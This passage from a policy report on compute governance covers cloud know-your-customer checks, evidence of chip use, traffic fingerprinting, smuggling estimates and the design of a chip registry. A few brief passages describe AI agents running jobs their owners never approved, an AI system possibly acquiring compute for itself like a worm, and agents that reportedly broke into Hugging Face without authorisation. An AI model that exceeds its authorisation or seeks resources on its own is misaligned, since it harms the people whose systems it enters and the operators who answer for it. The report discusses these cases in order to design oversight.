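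Aivres knew an unusual amount about this chain because it bought the chips, sold the racks and found the tenant. A registry form that covered only owners, operators and tenants would have missed that last role, so it should also have a line for whoever introduced the tenant, since one broker may introduce tenants at many sites. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* names Aivres as the supplier of Aolani Cloud, through which ByteDance planned to use 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The New York Times later found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell machines. Asia Times relays the finding that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

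The last link, who uses the chips and for what, is the hardest to check. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly attended the negotiations, though only INF signed the contract. Indosat could not tell from the contract whether INF would use the chips only for itself or partly for Fudan. Fudzilla reports that INF plans to use them for financial modelling and scientific work such as drug discovery, and INF told the Journal that it does no military research. Indosat can count the chip-hours, but it would have to rely on INF to say what they are used for.

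Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal in 2025. The racks have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so Indosat would now need a licence to keep INF as a tenant.

### KYC checks on large cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check the customers that use the most computing. A cloud company would add up the operations each customer had paid for. If the total passed a threshold, the company would have to identify the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report to the government only those customers that matched the government's "high-risk" profile. The government could tell the company to deny access to a customer of concern.

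A threshold set in operations is easy to apply because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 that sustains 40 per cent of its peak rate performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so the threshold comes to about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 H100s running for ninety days. At the same efficiency, INF's 2,304 Blackwell chips would take about eighteen months to reach it. A scheme designed to find frontier training would therefore have missed INF for more than a year, although export officials would want to know about it on the first day. To serve both purposes, a registry needs one threshold for the operations a customer uses and another for the capacity it holds.

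Egan and Heim want the government to revise the threshold regularly, as developers learn to train better models with less compute. They also want cloud companies to cooperate, since a customer could split its work among several of them. Competitors that share information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what companies may share. A registry would avoid much of this risk, because each company would report to the registrar instead of to its rivals.

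The two authors prefer checks to a ban on Chinese customers. They argue that an exported chip can't be recalled, whereas a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and cut that customer off at any time. They expect that under a ban, American companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, gives cloud companies a larger role. They would secure models against theft, keep records of use, verify facts about customers and their work, and enforce the rules by refusing capacity to customers who break them. Heim and colleagues compare these duties to those of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the law requires it. But an airline loses little by turning away one passenger, while a cloud company with a single large tenant, as Datasection seems to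 have had, could lose most of its income by enforcing the rules. For that reason, someone else should review its checks.

Neither paper would require a cloud company to investigate everyone who uses a chatbot, and Heim and colleagues leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model. A registry should have about the same limit. It should include whoever picks the model and the code, but not people who only type questions into the finished product.

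Privacy is the obvious objection. Heim and colleagues answer that a cloud company would mostly rely on non-confidential information it already has. That is a fair answer for the cloud company, but once the records reach a registrar, anyone who obtained them could see when each developer started a large run and how big it was. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, most records stay with the cloud company, which is better for privacy. However, the government then learns only about customers who fit a profile, and people who set up a front company will try not to fit it.

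The cost of the checks is a weaker objection. Heim and colleagues aim the rules at customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If a thorough investigation cost $50,000, it would add 0.5% to a $10 million bill. Losing customers to countries without such rules is a bigger risk for cloud companies, and both papers describe international adoption as essential in the long run.

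### Evidence of what the chips did

KYC checks examine the customer, so a registrar needs other evidence to find out how the chips were used. The table lists six kinds of this evidence, with the easiest to fake at the top.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Whom an auditor must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Somebody agreed to pay for capacity | Both parties | Ordinary business practice |
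| Billing accounts | An account used, or reserved, a number of chip-hours | Cloud seller | Ordinary business practice |
| Scheduler logs | A login ran a job on certain machines at a certain time | Whoever administers the cluster | Standard software, but outsiders rarely audit it |
| Attested device logs | A chip was in a known state, or did a measured amount of work | Chip maker, and whoever could extract the key | State reports are on sale; activity logs are a proposal |
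| Traffic records | Certain data entered or left the cluster | Whoever runs the taps and guards the building | Connection logs are routine; complete fingerprints are a design |
| Re-run samples | The declared work produces the declared result | The facility that repeats the work | Research |

Two companies can cooperate to write a false contract. An auditor can compare the contract with bank statements, which are harder to forge, but a payment doesn't show that anyone used the chips. The contract may still be the only document that names the tenant's customer or describes the model that customer ordered, so an auditor shouldn't ignore it just because it comes first in the table.

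Billing systems meter use automatically, and a cloud seller that falsifies billing records has to explain the effect on its revenue. These records are most informative when the customer pays by the hour. A customer that leases a whole cluster for three years pays the same amount no matter who uses the chips or how much.

The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines. Its log typically records which login submitted each job, which machines ran it, and when it started and stopped. On rented bare-metal servers, the tenant usually runs the scheduler, so the cloud seller may never see the log.

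An administrator can edit these logs. To make later changes detectable, the company could send the registrar a hash of the log every day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. The registrar could store it without learning what was in the log, and ask for the log itself only in an investigation. This wouldn't catch an administrator who wrote a false entry in the first place.

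Bills and logs are more useful together if different companies keep them. In the invented entry for Larkfield AI, Harbour Compute rents Larkfield 737,280 chip-hours. If Larkfield's scheduler logs show only 500,000, the chips may have been idle for the other 237,280, or Larkfield may have let somebody else use them without logging the jobs. An auditor should ask about the missing hours, because they would be enough for at least two GPT-3-sized training runs by Shavit's figures.

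An attested device log would come from the chip itself. Nvidia's Confidential Computing system can already sign a report on a chip's identity and the low-level software it has loaded, but this report describes the chip's state at the time of the request, not its past work. In 2023 Shavit proposed that chips keep some record of their work by occasionally saving a trace of the model in their memory, which inspectors would compare with the developer's declared training runs. Anyone who extracts a chip's key could forge such records, just as they could fake the chip's location.

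Network operators routinely log which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. A steady flow between a cluster in Jakarta and an address in Shanghai would be a useful clue about who was using the cluster. But a tenant can relay the traffic through a server in Singapore, and encryption hides the contents.

Re-running means repeating a sample of the work to see whether the result matches. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If Larkfield saved one every hour for sixty days, it would have 1,440 stretches of training between checkpoints. An auditor could pick 30 at random, start from the earlier checkpoint in each, and repeat the hour with the declared code and data. This would take about 2 per cent of the original compute. If Larkfield had falsified a tenth of the stretches, the auditor would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one.

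The results won't always match exactly. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and these differences grow as training goes on. The auditor has to tolerate some differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance. The auditor also needs proof that the registered chips did the original work, because Larkfield could have done an honest run elsewhere and presented it as this cluster's work.

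### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

One way to tie the work to the cluster is to fingerprint everything that goes in or out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this. It would sit on the cables between a cluster and the outside world, at a point where the data centre has already removed the outer layer of encryption. It would work like this:

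1. The device captures each packet of data that enters or leaves the cluster.
2. It replaces parts of the packet's header that the company could use to hide a message, and adjusts the timing, since the gaps between packets can carry a code too.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the auditor.
4. The company stores the contents.
5. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The company sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and repeats the declared work. The auditor doesn't see the data directly.

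The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, which matters most if they are rival governments. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the company a copy of everything the device sends to the auditor. The company can check that only correct hashes leave, but can't alter them. The new header values must be unpredictable, or attackers could hijack connections, but neither side may choose them. The company and the auditor would generate them together, using a protocol that works like a fair coin toss.

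The auditor needs to check only a random sample of the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it, however much traffic there was. The same calculation applies to checks for missing chips.

Storage could be a burden. The design assumes a cluster that runs a chatbot for outside customers, and such services often send replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token comes with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a 1,000-token reply has some 200 kilobytes of packaging around a few kilobytes of text. A single 100-gigabit connection running at full speed would fill more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of storage a day, and the company would have to keep the data for as long as the agreement required.

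The paper specifies a device and assesses its feasibility, but doesn't report a trial of a working one. It estimates that a demonstration model would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is meant to suit existing sites with 100,000 chips or more.

Even if the device works, a company could still run an undeclared job. The device is meant to stop the results from getting out unnoticed. A secretly trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte, and the company would struggle to explain a transfer of that size. If it kept the model inside and used it to answer customers, the answers wouldn't match those the auditor got by rerunning the work on the declared model.

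A terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody watches the building so that nothing can bypass the device, but they leave it to others to work out how. That is a large assumption, since Huang and Lin found Chinese companies flying suitcases of hard drives abroad. The design also does nothing about messages hidden in customers' prompts, because nobody can dictate how customers word them. It doesn't cover clusters that the company never declared, and it leaves it to other researchers to develop methods for repeating the work and judging whether it was lawful.

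A device like this would be excessive for a commercial registry and makes more sense for a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat. Until somebody builds one and tests it against attacks, most registrars will have to compare bills with scheduler logs and interview people about the differences.

### Whose account, which person, whose purpose

"Who used the chips?" combines three questions: whose account the work ran under, which person gave the command, and whose purpose the work served. The answers are usually compatible, so people treat the three as one question, but four cases show how the answers can conflict.

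| Case | Whose account | Which person | Whose purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | Known | Unknown | Usually the account holder's |
| Stolen credential | Known, but misleading | The log names the wrong one | The thief's |
| Front customer | Known | Known | A hidden client's |
| AI agent outside its instructions | Known | Nobody gave that command | Not one the account holder approved |

Many teams share a login because it is convenient. If ten engineers at Larkfield submit jobs as "train-admin", Harbour knows that Larkfield used the chips, but neither company can easily tell which engineer started a run. This matters little if the registry only records how much compute Larkfield has, but it matters a lot after an incident, when one of the ten may have been running a private project. Larkfield should therefore give each engineer a separate login.

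When someone uses a stolen credential, evidence that the work took place can make a false attribution more convincing. If a thief copies an engineer's access key and runs jobs on 64 of Larkfield's chips at night, the jobs will appear in the scheduler log under the engineer's name. Signed device logs would confirm that the chips did the work, and an auditor who repeated it would get the same result, but neither test would reveal the theft. A login from an unfamiliar address might reveal it. The bill might too if Larkfield pays by the hour, because at two dollars per chip-hour the thief would add about $1,000 for each eight-hour night. The registry should let a tenant mark an allocation as disputed, so that the thief's work doesn't stay in Larkfield's name during the investigation.

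A front customer can pass every technical test. Larkfield rents the chips, its engineers submit the jobs, and the work is exactly as declared. The only error in the registry entry is that it lists no customer for Larkfield, when another company is paying for the model and will receive it. The evidence of this is mostly outside the data centre, in where the money came from and who attended the negotiations. As with Megaspeed's lender, such clues justify questions but don't prove anything. Fudan's reported presence at the Indosat talks could mean that the university had a claim on the chips, or only that INF's founder brought colleagues.

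The most useful question about a suspected front is where the finished model went. A client that has paid for a training run wants the model, so the tenant eventually has to send the client the file or give it access. An investigator could ask Larkfield to show who has downloaded the model since training ended, and check the answer against the cluster's traffic logs.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, complicate the second question. An engineer may give an agent a goal, an account and a budget, and the agent then decides which jobs to run. If it uses her login, commands she never saw are logged under her name. Each agent should therefore have its own login, tied to an employee responsible for it, and the company should keep a record of the instructions it gave the agent. An investigator could then compare the agent's actions with its instructions.

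Egan and Heim warned in a footnote that an AI system might behave like a computer worm and try to acquire compute for itself, and that cloud companies should therefore make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This check would make it harder for an agent to open an account under an invented name, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already had its owner's account or one that broke into someone else's.

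When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their operator was correctly known but had not authorised the break-in. In such a case, a registry should keep the operator's name on the entry, because the operator supplied the compute and can stop the agents. The registry should separately record that the conduct was unauthorised and who concluded this, since an operator whose agents have done damage has an obvious reason to deny authorising it.

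## Finding compute that was never registered

Timing a chip's reply, tracing its owner and auditing its tenant all start from a registry entry, so none of these checks can be used on a cluster that a company never declared. Every entry in the registry can be accurate even though an undeclared cluster is training a model.

Nuclear inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had a large secret uranium enrichment programme, partly housed in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq's declarations had been broadly correct but badly incomplete. The IAEA has since treated correctness and completeness as separate questions.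 To judge completeness, it also examines satellite images, trade records and traces of nuclear material that inspectors pick up on cloth swabs.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names the nuclear regime as one of its models. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of undeclared material, but chips leave no such traces. Unregistered chips might instead be found through their manufacture and shipping, or through the electricity they use and the heat they give off when running.

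### Stock reconciliation

A registrar can start with bookkeeping. Nuclear accountants take a site's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with a physical count. The same sum works for chips. Here is a year at an invented company:

| | H100s |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 50,000 |
| Received | + 20,000 |
| Resold | − 5,000 |
| Scrapped | − 1,000 |
| Should remain | 64,000 |
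| Counted | 62,500 |
| Unexplained | 1,500 |

The 1,500 missing chips have a total TPP of about 24 million, twice the threshold in the US remote-access rule.

There may be an innocent explanation. Some of the chips could have been on a lorry between two sites on the day of the count, or at a repair shop. The company may have recorded a sale late or entered a delivery twice. Newer hardware adds confusion over units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that one GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, so a seller that counts superchips and a buyer that counts B200s will report figures that differ by a factor of two. Experts make such mistakes too. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers once failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. That inflated their worldwide total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing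 power of one H100, measured by peak 8-bit speed.)

Nuclear plants can be unable to account for large amounts of material even when none has been stolen or diverted, because some of it sticks to their equipment. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up this way at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so a company should eventually be able to explain what happened to each missing one.

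A registry could therefore ask for an explanation of any gap within thirty days, and send an inspector at once if the gap exceeds 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. Under that rule, the invented company would get a visit. A percentage threshold would work less well, because 1 per cent is 640 chips at this company but 10,000 at a company with a million chips. The registrar should also keep a running total. Otherwise a company could lose 400 chips every quarter, stay below the limit each time, and be 1,600 short by the end of the year.

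Bloomberg's reporting allows a rough version of this sum for Megaspeed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes it as saying that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI puts the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 150 times the limit of 758. A registrar would have had good reason to ask for their serial numbers, although some may have been in storage or lawfully resold, and Megaspeed denies diverting any.

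Reconciliation can't find chips that were missing from the opening stock. If the invented company began with 53,000 H100s but declared only 50,000, it could keep the other 3,000 at an unlisted site and its books would still balance every year. The registrar can check the opening figure against manufacturers' sales records, though these may show only a sale to a distributor. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stock only once, when the treaty began.

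### Production and customs records

A registrar can check the registry as a whole by comparing the number of chips in it with the number that factories made. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset that tracks shipments across the major designers. The registrar can also work out production from components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* separates a finished chip's main inputs into logic dies, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. If a designer registered 900,000 chips in a quarter but its packaging company had finished a million, the registrar would ask about the other 100,000.

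Outside estimates of production are too rough to reveal a single facility. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 2 million H100s. An estimate that was 5 per cent too low would miss 100,000 H100-equivalents that quarter. A registrar with legal access to the factories' books could count chips much more accurately, but a factory can count correctly and still have the wrong name for its customer. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says that Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo.

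Customs records can reveal large flows between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference. An exporter who breaks US rules has a reason to disguise the goods, but the importer can declare them honestly because selling the chips is legal inside China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference was spent on eight-chip servers at $264,000 each, the price on Shanghai Kezhan's shipping papers, it would have bought about 12,000 servers containing 97,000 chips.

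However, customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go first, so ordinary servers shipped from Malaysia to China through Singapore could produce a similar mismatch. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with smuggling. A sudden rise in trade is also ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, but Malaysia was building many data centres at the time.

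Individual shipping and purchase records can reveal very small numbers of chips, if the records name the chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, usually as part of larger contracts. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the total. Its method would miss a shipment like Kezhan's, whose papers described the goods as storage chassis.

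### Power connections and satellite images

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and that sites with hundreds of thousands of chips need transmission lines visible from space. It suggests visiting any site with unusually high power use.

The 1,500 missing H100s would need only about 2 megawatts, including the rest of their servers. An electricity company could list every customer that began drawing that much in the past year. Most would be factories, warehouses and ordinary data centres, so inspectors would have to find out which was which. A site with its own gas generators wouldn't be on the list.

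Power readings are also an imprecise measure of computing capacity, because some chips do much more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with 800 for H100s and 1,300 for GB200 racks, so an inspector who knew only a site's power could misjudge its capacity by a factor of nearly three.

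Satellite images help to separate data centres from other buildings. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units, estimate from the number and size of the fans how much heat each unit can remove, and work back to the power of the computers inside:

computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

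The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts, or roughly 57,000 to 112,000 H100s. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

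Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. That seems optimistic for a site nobody has mentioned. Epoch AI usually starts from a news story or permit that names a town or county, and still warns that it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Someone could also hide a cluster in a factory that already has large fans and a substation.

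Inspectors can combine the images with other clues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests infrared images, visits to suspect sites, and records from companies that supply data centres with specialised parts other than chips. It also recommends checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, which might add little to a large site's electricity use. At a 100-megawatt site, inspectors could easily mistake the 2 megawatts used by 1,500 H100s for extra cooling in a hot summer.

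### Public lists of data centres

Researchers have already collected some of this evidence. Epoch AI estimated that its open database of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure of 15 per cent was a share of chips, not of computing capacity.

Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 projects outside the United States. It has no minimum size, so it includes some small sites. They used an AI search tool to ask about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and found projects in 123. But they stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024 and included planned projects, so a site in the dataset may never have opened. Most entries have no chip count. They warn that some governments deliberately underreport, especially for supercomputers, and that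 China is underrepresented. Federal Reserve researchers (2026) likewise treated Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

A registrar can estimate how many sites its registry is missing by comparing it with an independent, open list. Suppose a country's registry has 400 sites and the independent list has 150, of which 120 (80 per cent) are also in the registry. If the registry has the same share of all sites in the country, there are 500 sites, of which 100 are unregistered. The independent list includes 30 of those, and the other 70 are on neither list.

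Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, but here owners decide whether to register. An owner who hides a site from the registry will usually hide it from journalists too, so the true number of unregistered sites is probably above 100. The estimate is more useful for finding careless owners than determined cheats.

### Whistleblowers

An electrician, an accountant or a freight clerk may know about a cluster that is too small for a satellite to find. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well in an international agreement. A tip can reveal a single rack and may include details an image can't show, such as the customer's name. It can also be mistaken or malicious, so an inspector should check it against shipping papers or visit the site before anyone accuses the owner. A small, secretive project may also employ few people willing to talk.

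The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme at BIS to pay for tips about illegal chip exports, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026) reports that a whistleblower whose information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. On a $10 million fine, the reward would be $1 million to $3 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager who might lose his job for talking.

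The bill pays a reward only if BIS collects money, so a true tip about a shell company with no assets, or about a buyer in Shanghai beyond the reach of US courts, might earn nothing. It also covers only illegal exports, so an employee who reported a lawfully purchased but unregistered cluster would get no reward. A registry would need its own reward programme for such reports, and could pay a fixed sum for each undeclared chip that an inspector finds.

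The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk", meaning the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The full House had apparently not voted on either by early December. The Senate-passed bill is not among the three chip bills that The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists in the Senate's defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

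### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Grunewald and Fist made the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling in a CNAS report (2025). They used news reports about smugglers and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings around 400, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. They called these data patchy and likely unreliable. To estimate smuggling for all of 2024, they multiplied a plausible number of sellers by a plausible volume for each. Their central estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

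Epoch AI's April 2026 report is the most thorough estimate of the total so far. It approaches the number from two directions.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If 100,000 reported chips really reached China, the total smuggled would be a million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but only 125,000 at 80 per cent. The method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

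To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch AI followed CNAS and multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

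| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These figures are Epoch AI's versions of the three estimates, so the CNAS figure differs slightly from the rounded one. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which also publishes *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, based its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale method also comes from CNAS, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

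Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the reported total for diverted compute. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to servers that Super Micro employees allegedly diverted, and 111,000 to chips missing from Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not charged anyone with sending the Megaspeed chips to China. The $3.2 billion customs mismatch is a more independent source, and it supports the view that smuggling is large, but it is still hard to tell whether the total is nearer 300,000 or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

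### Chips made in China

A registry run by the United States and its allies would also lack entries for chips that Chinese companies make and use in China. Nobody has to smuggle these chips across a border, so export records and mismatches in customs data won't reveal them.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a much smaller share today. Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of chips. The Horinger site alone has over a hundred times the computing power of the 758 H100s set as the limit, and Epoch AI projects it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early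 2028.

High-bandwidth memory is probably the best thing to watch. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Sales records from the three foreign memory makers could therefore help set an upper limit on estimates of Chinese production. This check will become less reliable as Chinese factories make more memory.

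Until China joins, a registrar should include a separate estimate for Chinese chips, with a range, in any worldwide total. Omitting this estimate would make the registry appear to cover nearly all AI compute.

### How much hidden compute matters

If somebody hid 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. They would need about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked.

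That time falls quickly with better hardware and methods. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Both chips can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The last column assumes they have cut the number needed to a quarter.

| Hidden chips | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 16-bit | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 8-bit | A quarter as many operations, 8-bit |
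|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 H100s | 1,949 days | 975 days | 244 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 292 days | 146 days | 37 days |
| 10,000 B200s | 129 days | 64 days | 16 days |

By this measure, the 1,500 chips missing from the invented company's books would be a minor worry in 2023 and a serious one a few years later. Satellite detection becomes less useful for the same reason. A 10-megawatt site with GB200 racks would hold about 6,000 B200s, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 108 days using 8-bit numbers.

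How quickly hidden chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations also depends on whether they are together. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were in one cluster, they could do it in less than five days, even at 16-bit precision. But one Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A cluster of 300 H100s would take about 27 years. Owners of separate clusters could link them over the internet, with some loss of speed, if they were willing to work together.

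Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the 1,500 missing H100s run at 10 per cent of their peak, they can produce about 740,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 15,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. Someone who had stolen a leading model, or downloaded an open one, could therefore start running it on a small hidden cluster immediately. TPP may also understate how much newer chips help with running models, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

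A treaty registry could use these figures to decide how often to count chips, so that it would notice missing chips before anyone could finish a forbidden training run on them. With one count a year and a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run, about 8,000 missing H100s running at 16 bits could reach the limit between counts, as could about 1,800 B200s running at 8 bits. Counting every three months would raise the B200 figure to about 7,000.

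## Running the registry, giving access to it and overseeing it

Counting chips every three months may reveal missing ones in time, but a rented cluster can change tenants several times between counts. The registrar has to decide which changes companies must report as they happen, which can wait for a regular report, and who may read the results.

### Quarterly returns and event reports

In the invented entry for Harbour Compute, Larkfield AI rents 512 B200s until 29 April 2027. Suppose Harbour files quarterly returns, each describing the last day of the quarter and due thirty days later.

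| Date | What happens | Tenant in the registry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2027 | Larkfield's rental ends | No return filed yet |
| 30 April | Harbour files its return for 31 March | Larkfield |
| 1 May | A new tenant, Fenwick Labs, takes the chips | Larkfield |
| 29 June | Fenwick finishes and leaves | Larkfield |
| 30 July | Harbour files its return for 30 June | None |

The registry is wrong for three months, and the new return doesn't mention Fenwick, even though Harbour answered every question truthfully. By Shavit's figures, Fenwick had enough computing power in its sixty days for about nineteen GPT-3-sized training runs, assuming the chips ran at their peak rate.

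Harbour could instead list every tenant it had during the quarter. The registrar would then learn about Fenwick, but only a month after Fenwick had left. Monthly returns are faster. Under the US reporting deadline that National Law Review described, BIS should learn by 4 January 2027 of a sale made on 1 December 2026.

If Harbour had to report a new tenant within seven days, the registrar would know about Fenwick by 8 May. But when no event report arrives, the registrar can't tell whether nothing has changed or the company has failed to report a change. A periodic return makes the company sign a complete list of its tenants, so leaving one out becomes a false statement.

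US securities law uses both. Large investment managers list their shareholdings every quarter, within 45 days of its end. Anyone who buys more than 5 per cent of a listed company and wants to influence it has five business days to report. A compute registry could combine them in the same way:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Sale or other transfer of chips | Seven days, with confirmation from the buyer |
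| New tenant above the rental threshold | Seven days |
| Change of shareholder, director or chief executive | Two weeks |
| Large reallocation inside a company | Seven days |
| Full list of chips, sites and tenants | Every quarter |

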